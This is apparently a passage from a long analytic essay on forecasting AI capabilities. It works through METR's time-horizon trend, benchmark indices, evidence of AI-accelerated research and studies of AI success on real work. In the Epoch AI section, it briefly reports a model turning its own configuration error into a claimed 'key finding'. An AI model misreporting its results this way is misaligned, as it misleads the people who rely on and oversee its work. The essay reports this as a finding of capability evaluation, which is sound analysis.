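Better support comes from a separate set of forecasts, made in a Metaculus tournament that offered prize money. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

People who already expect rapid progress don't share this tendency to forecast it too late. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and AI 2027's benchmark predictions were mostly too early. AI researchers were wrong about mathematics, but they did better in an older survey. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that they had got the pace of progress "just right" overall.

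It is harder to establish that whole occupations change later than forecast. The failed predictions about radiologists and AI agents in the workforce suggest that they do, as does a report, relayed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely more on AI agents. But these predictions came from prominent people making bold statements, while most of the benchmark forecasts came from surveys and panels, so the difference in how they turned out may be due to who was forecasting.

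Panels have been more accurate about jobs. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now. Researchers also give later dates when asked about occupations rather than tasks. In the 2016 survey, their median forecast was 45 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years until every occupation could be fully automated, although the two events are nearly the same.

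AI revenue and use have grown faster than some forecasters expected. Revenue exceeded the forecasts in the AI Digest survey and AI 2027, as well as those of the superforecasters on Todd's panel, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The general rule that AI reaches benchmarks earlier than forecast but has practical effects later is therefore wrong about spending and use. It holds up better for replacing people, where most of the predictions that missed their dates came from those building or promoting the technology.

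Driverless cars are the longest-running example here of an AI service that has attracted customers without replacing most human work. By the spring of 2025, less than five years after opening to the public, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, but people still did almost all of the driving in the United States.

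## Fitting a trend and extending it 24 months

Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 by extending a line on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Many claims about what AI will do within two years depend on the same chart. Extending the line takes a single multiplication, but choosing which line to draw and interpreting its points are harder.

### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

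*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as spotting which of four file names belongs to a script, take a person a few seconds, and the hardest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a program that tests share-trading strategies.

The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, times of one, two and four hours give the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, the researchers estimated the length.

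Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. For tasks with graded scores, METR set a pass mark based on human performance, so every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

METR next fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

> probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, and the fit picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/2, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The steepness β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to use when written as odds:

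> odds of success = (h / t)^β

If β is 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of success.

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

> ln h = a + b × release date
>
> doubling time = ln 2 / b

In the 2025 data, the growth rate b was about 0.00335 per day, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.00335 = 207 days, or just under seven months. To find the margin of error, METR repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The 95% interval was 166 to 240 days.

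Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling time more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon drops, but the slope barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

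### Which tasks and which years

The doubling time is much less stable when METR changes the tasks or the starting year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and compared the results with those from the old suite. The table gives its doubling times in months, converted from days.

| Models released since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
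| 2019 | 6.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 2024 | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |

The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 by a fifth. It lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that it never had a rigid rule for choosing tasks. Extending the trend 24 months gives 21-fold growth in the horizon with the old suite and 48-fold with the new one.

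The starting year matters even more. On the new suite, the trend since 2019 implies 13-fold growth over 24 months, while the trend since 2024 implies about 300-fold growth. A later start reflects current conditions better but leaves fewer models to fit. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a line from 2024 onwards, they had only seven models and put little confidence in the result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, from November 2026, of a 3.6-month doubling time, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. A naive extension of this trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027. The paper also introduces a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original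 suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

### Twenty-four months from a 40-hour horizon

To extend the trend from a horizon of h₀ today, with a doubling time of d months, the forecaster calculates:

> horizon after 24 months = h₀ × 2^(24/d)

A reasonable starting point for the extrapolation is a task length of 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is rounded and third-hand, but it fits the older measurements. On METR's January suite, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 121 minutes. Reaching 40 hours by September 2026 takes 4.3 doublings in about 17 months, or just under four months per doubling.

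| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Horizon after 24 months | As full-time work by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2025 estimate) | 3.4 | 430 hours | 2.6 months |
| 4.9 months (upper end, November 2026) | 4.9 | 1,190 hours | 7 months |
| 3.6 months (central, November 2026) | 6.7 | 4,060 hours | 2 years |
| 2.1 months (lower end, November 2026) | 11.4 | 110,000 hours | 55 years |

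After 24 months, the forecasts from the two ends of METR's interval differ by a factor of more than 90, because the doubling time is in the exponent. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon today is about 17 hours instead of 40, every figure in the table is 2.3 times too high, and at a 3.6-month doubling time each level arrives about four months later than forecast.

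A forecast of when the horizon will pass a stated level is less sensitive. Suppose the claim is that AI will reach a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. That is 50 times today's horizon, or 5.6 doublings, which would take 12 months at the fastest rate in the table, 20 at METR's central estimate, 28 at 4.9 months per doubling and 40 at seven. The claim comes true within 24 months if the doubling time is shorter than about 4.3 months. METR's central estimate is below that threshold and the upper end of its interval is above it, so the claim looks more likely than not, but far from certain.

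Kwa and colleagues made such a forecast in the original paper, extrapolating to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. The long-run trend gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. If the current pace holds, the horizon will pass 167 hours around the middle of 2027, about two years before the long-run trend's central date and outside its interval. That interval accounted for noise in the data but not for a change in the trend, which Kwa and colleagues had named as one of their two largest sources of uncertainty.

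AI could reach any of these horizons without surpassing people. A task's length is based on how long it took people who succeeded at it, so a 4,060-hour horizon would mean that AI succeeds half the time at work that takes a skilled person two years. A specialist might succeed every time and do it better. METR's human testers often failed, however. The same calculation gave them a horizon of 1.5 hours, which the researchers consider artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task.

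### From half the time to almost always

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. With two points on the logistic curve, a forecaster can convert a 50% horizon to the horizon at a higher success rate. METR originally reported horizons for GPT-5 of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, the second of which tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the results came out.

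A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds formula gives:

> 4 = (137 / 25)^β
>
> β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 = 1.386 / 1.701 = 0.815

A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1:

> 99 = (137 / t)^0.815
>
> t = 137 / 99^(1/0.815) = 137 / 281 = 0.49 minutes

By this calculation, an agent that succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person two hours was 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

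The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

> probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon on the logistic curve | With a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
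| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | half a minute | 2 minutes |

Ord's model explains why long tasks are harder: they offer more opportunities to fail. It also gives lower chances of success on tasks beyond the horizon, with GPT-5 having a 9% chance on an eight-hour task, compared with 26% on the logistic curve. But it implies that the 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon for every AI model, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter.

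Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain the mismatch. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same chance of failure, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. A buyer who knows which third a task belongs to therefore has better information than either curve provides.

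METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since a perfect agent would score only 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible. Deriving the 99% horizon from the curve, as above, gives a result that is very sensitive to the 80% horizon. Changing GPT-5's 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 20 cuts the implied 99% horizon from 29 seconds to 14, and changing it to 30 minutes raises the implied 99% horizon to 54 seconds.

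The trends at 50% and 80% success are nearly parallel, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days in the 2025 paper, and METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, raising the requirement from 50% to 80% would delay the forecast date by about nine months, the time the horizon takes to grow 5.5-fold at the current pace. Raising it from 50% to 99% would delay the date by 29 months on the logistic curve, or 22 in Ord's model. A forecaster who used the 50% trend for work that requires 99% success would therefore predict a date that is too early by roughly the full 24 months of the forecast.

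### One index for many tests

The ECI, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, covers more ground than METR's mostly software-based tasks but uses a similar statistical model:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit estimates all three from the available results. It can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark if each shares benchmarks with other models.

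In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, a five-point gain would have taken over four months, but the two models came out about two months apart.

Extending the line from an ECI of 174 gives 202 in 24 months. A single ECI value has no meaning on its own, so the forecast is only that the best model will improve about as much over the next two years as it did over the last two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the trade-off in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*: METR's measure is easy to interpret because it is tied to human working time, while the ECI loses that link in order to combine many different tests.

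The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to restore the link with its Rosetta scale, which covers both people and AI models. The lab entered each human group as though it were another AI model, using that group's published benchmark scores. The scale's units differ from the ECI's.

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
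| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The lab got its October 2027 date for top performers by drawing a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each point in time. The 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028.

That interval is surely too narrow. The lab lists only two scores for top performers, the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH and the top player's 90% on a geography test called GeoBench. AI passed the medallist's score in 2024, so that score can hardly explain why top performers rank so far above GPT-5. The GeoBench score probably accounts for most of the gap, so the forecast that AI will reach the level of the best people in late 2027 may depend largely on that one score.

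The choice of tests also explains why average people outranked domain experts. The scale rates a benchmark as harder the worse AI models do on it, so common-sense tests that people find easy can count as very hard. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, a test of intuition about simple physics, and the fit counted this as evidence of extraordinary capability. The skilled generalists had mostly taken tests like GPQA Diamond, on which they scored 22%, and nobody had given those tests to average people.

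The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab dealt with this by removing eight of its 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones. It also tried filling the gaps with estimated scores, which moved most of the expert groups back above the average person. The average person still ranked higher than the lab thought plausible. More data might fix the ranking, but one number still couldn't describe how an AI model compares with people at different kinds of tasks. A person who can solve doctoral-level chemistry problems can also predict where a ball will roll, while a model may manage only the chemistry.

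### Problems with the ruler

METR has the least human timing data for long tasks, which matter most for current models. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lacked a valid human time. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the suite had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. When a model succeeds at almost every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

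The longer tasks added in November help with this but can't fully solve it. If AI reached a horizon of 4,060 hours, checking it with new human times would mean paying several people to spend two years each on the same task, and by then both the tools and the task would probably be out of date. Researchers will have to estimate the lengths of such tasks instead of measuring them, and nobody can tell from a chart whether those estimates are right.

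METR also biases its estimates of how long tasks take people by leaving out failed attempts. Often fewer than half the attempts at long tasks succeed. The recorded times therefore come from quicker or better-suited people, which makes the tasks look shorter than they were for the whole group. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR also gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the distortion would grow with task length and could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

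Familiarity with the work matters even more. On a few real issues from METR's software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR's horizons correspond to the contractors' times, so an experienced employee might need only two to eight hours for work that takes a newcomer 40. At the current pace, using the experienced employee's time instead makes the forecast date eight to 15 months later.

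Other benchmarks give quite different horizons, though their growth rates are closer together. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). It put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days, but suspected it was too short because the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks would take a contractor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google observed inside companies at a small fraction of those extrapolated from METR's chart.

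### Equal steps on the chart, unequal steps in ability

METR's chart plots task length on a logarithmic axis, so going from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether those steps are equally hard for AI. They refitted METR's 228 tasks with a flexible curve, which let difficulty rise faster over some lengths than others. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time people take. The jump from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

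Reading instructions may be part of the reason, because it makes a task longer without making it harder. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

This matters for trends that start in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. The leading models had left the flat stretch by early 2025, which took less improvement in ability than the chart suggests. They then kept up or increased the pace on the steeper part. Nguyen and Fithian's result means that doublings at different points on the chart may represent different amounts of progress. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and their result gives no reason to expect that growth to slow down.

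Lewis (2026) takes this objection much further in *General capability*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, require an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every unit represents the same amount. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better, because a small rise in score could reflect a giant leap in capability, or a large rise only a slight improvement.

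The ECI has been rising in roughly a straight line and the time horizon exponentially, though both describe much the same models. At recent rates, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about four ECI points. People can therefore correctly describe AI progress as either steady or explosive, depending on which measure they use.

Lewis's objection defeats claims that AI will be "ten times smarter" in two years. It is much weaker against a claim about a specific event, such as AI drafts beating specialists' drafts in 80 of 100 lease reviews, because that claim is true or false whatever the scale. The scale still affects the forecast, because the forecaster has to assume that some measure will keep rising in a straight line. Trying two or three measures and comparing the predicted dates gives a rough idea of how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

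### Why the trend may bend

METR reports that an exponential curve fits the horizons up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR has no evidence that the curve is levelling off. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its first half, so we can't tell from past data where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference after 24 months. A horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 4,060 hours. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months but each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches about 1,600 hours. If each later one takes 10% less time, it reaches about 55,000 hours.

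One or two models aren't enough to tell which of these is happening. *AI 2027* projected an accelerating trend, with an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo called it strong evidence against the scenario's curve and couldn't see how the horizon could grow eightfold by December. A model reached three hours the following April, so the curve had been too steep, but the horizon had still grown sevenfold in eight months.

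Limits on computing power are the most obvious reason for a slowdown. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total, which depends on chips, electricity and money. Better algorithms could offset some of the slowdown. Progress could also slow if the next tasks need more judgement and are harder to score automatically. For example, METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

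The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now helps to build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access to internal data, estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

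Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lewis's objection applies here too. Anthropic's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the rate of progress has doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

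By contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own work a month earlier, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

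Both findings could be right, because the companies may use AI differently and Anthropic may be further ahead in automating its research. Google's position has also become less clear. In late November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. On balance, the evidence favours some acceleration at the leading companies, but its size is very uncertain.

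Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response to METR's estimate. They all now expect that during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough at research that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If they are right, a line fitted to past models will be too low for most of the next 24 months.

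Forecasters who adjust the trend for AI speeding up AI research risk counting the same speed-up twice, because some of the models behind the 3.6-month doubling time were already products of the faster research. Halving the doubling time to 1.8 months because AI has doubled the pace of research would give a horizon of about 410,000 hours in 24 months, or two centuries of full-time work.

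## From test scores to success in real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program marks most of the results. Ordinary work seldom has either, so forecasters have to discount the benchmark trend when they make predictions about work. Until the autumn of 2026, they mostly had to guess how much to discount it. OpenAI and Google have now published figures on how well AI does on the tasks their own staff give it.

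### Success rates inside OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That was up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report covering January to July, explains how the company made such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the success rates leave out every task whose outcome it couldn't determine. OpenAI didn't time anyone doing the same work, so a task's length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed.

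If the November figures follow the same rules, that last exclusion probably makes them too high for research work as a whole. Confirming that an experiment was worth doing is much harder than confirming that a program runs, so the excluded tasks likely need the most judgement.

The September report also shows that, over six months, people stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

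The trend in success rates is harder to interpret than the level, because researchers changed what they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A researcher who delegated equal numbers of the two would see a 52% success rate. With four checks for every coding task, the same agents would succeed 68% of the time.

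OpenAI's staff did shift in that direction. Between January and August, they used agents more for every category of research work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. They also gave agents longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far these two changes offset each other.

The success rates can be converted into time horizons with METR's logistic curve. This requires treating each band as a single length, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second. For October:

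> odds of success at 2.8 hours = 46 / 54 = 0.852
>
> odds of success at 5.7 hours = 35 / 65 = 0.538
>
> β = ln(0.852 / 0.538) / ln 2 = 0.66

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness β | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

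The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months. At METR's latest estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold. The 80% horizon barely moved, but that result is much less reliable because it comes from drawing a curve through two points and extending it to tasks far shorter than those at either point.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

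Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's chart, did a similar analysis using data from both companies. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared these with the horizons observed at work. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with horizons 111 and 114 times as long.

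Naam also estimated that the leading models had a benchmark-based 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes in the table above, and about nine minutes at Google. The ratios for matched models are a fairer measure of the gap, because a company's staff can't be expected to get the results of a model they weren't using.

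Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The table supports this weakly at the 50% level and strongly at the less reliable 80% level.

Naam's essay discusses three objections that could shrink the gap. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. But GPT-6 Astra's reported working-week horizon gives a similar result without the ECI. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and dividing 40 hours by 5.5 gives an 80% horizon of about seven hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies about six and a half hours.

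Another objection is that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of the other two. Its lead would have to be about 20 ECI points, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings of the horizon and each doubling corresponds to about four points. Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by only five points, and OpenAI's next model roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

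The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent for something no one could do, perhaps because the data don't exist. Suppose one in five of the tasks in OpenAI's figures was impossible. The October success rates on the remaining tasks would then be 57.5% and 43.75%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. Naam's ratio would fall sharply, from 33 to about 12, but a gap would remain, and the one-in-five assumption may be too generous.

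METR and OpenAI may also be measuring human time differently. METR's times are for people new to the code, while OpenAI doesn't specify whose time its classifier estimates. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, a task it rates at 12 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers between one hour and three and a half. This alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about two- to seven-fold.

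Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of task an employee can delegate without checking the result. But calling the charts "wrong" goes too far, because much of the gap could come from comparing the time an insider takes with the time a newcomer takes.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI avoided most of these problems by giving AI models the work its employees do and marking the results as it would an employee's. In October, it tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt at each task without human help.

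Epoch AI scored the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean the task was fine to automate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The work on every task would have been sent back if a person had submitted it.

The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Elsewhere they could fail to notice their own mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra did while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A careless researcher might set the limit too low, but most researchers would have noticed that a fifth of the results were empty.

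Fable 5.1 had trouble with design. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, it produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer made a simple chart.

By November, both leading developers had released better models. Epoch AI again tried six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. None met its employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

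A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may be meeting the easier requirements first. For instance, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

However, Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. It now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep showing failure until no tasks are left, so the number of tasks dropped deserves as much attention as the average score.

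The standard may also be a little unfair to the models. It is meant for finished staff work, and a new hire with one attempt and no chance to ask questions might miss it too. Epoch AI didn't report how new hires would do under those conditions.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

Epoch AI's 11 tasks come from one small research group. Two larger tests use work from many occupations, and they give opposite impressions.

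GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led by winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

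The Remote Labor Index, published by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and product design. An AI passes a project if a reasonable client would accept its work. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent in the early results passed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

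GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on almost two-fifths of GDPval's tasks but produced acceptable work on fewer than one in 50 of the freelance projects. Part of the reason is that the projects took a mean of 29 hours, while GDPval tasks take an expert about seven on average. The projects also require drawings, video and 3D models, which GPT-5 could hardly produce, and GDPval provides precise instructions and all the files the AI needs.

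Both tests and the models have changed since then, and the early freelance results describe AI from more than a year ago. But the gap is still in the same direction. In June, Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents rarely met professional standards on a new benchmark from Scale AI.

The choice of occupations affects the result too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks don't justify paying for the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law. That selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but leaving out government and real estate would make the evidence worse for judging a claim that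 AI will do most office work.

### When longer tasks are hardly harder

The largest study of AI at work finds much higher success rates, and it contradicts METR on how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, then wrote up to two examples of each, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example.

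People with experience of the job then gave the results more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits, though it only just meets the requirements. An 8 means the work is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of the results got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9. Even a 9 doesn't show "superhuman" performance, which would require much more than beating an average worker.

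The fitted curve for a rating of at least 7 is:

> ln(odds of success) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

The success rate falls from about 70% on five-minute tasks to 54% on 24-hour tasks. METR's curves are far steeper. The table shows the success rate each dataset implies for a task ten times as long as one on which AI succeeds 60% of the time.

| Data | Steepness β | Success on the longer task |
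|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 0.815 | 19% |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, October 2026 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Worker ratings | 0.12 | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues describe progress under a steep curve as a crashing wave. Workers see AI fail at nearly all tasks of a certain length and then, soon afterwards, succeed at nearly all of them. They describe progress under a flat curve as a rising tide, in which AI gets somewhat better at everything at once. They find a rising tide in almost every family of jobs, and newer models raised success on short and long tasks by about the same amount.

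OpenAI's data come from real work, yet they are nearly as steep as METR's curves. This doesn't fit the explanation that METR's curves are steep because its tasks are artificial and the workers' curve is flat because their tasks are realistic.

The number of steps that depend on each other is a better candidate explanation. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be interpreted as a measure of this dependence. A mistake in the second hour of debugging can ruin the remaining six, whereas a mistake in one section of a long report leaves the other sections intact. Much software work is like the debugging example, while the occupational tasks were mostly writing.

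The method probably also flattens the curve. Workers estimated how long each task takes, and random errors in those estimates would make any real relationship with length look weaker. The GPT-4 filter removed tasks on which AI was no use. Raters judged the text without having to act on it, so they could easily have missed errors that only show up in use. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8%. That is still about twice the share of Harvey's assignments that the best model fully passed in October 2026, even though Mertens and colleagues tested older models. Harvey's tasks are longer and its marking is stricter.

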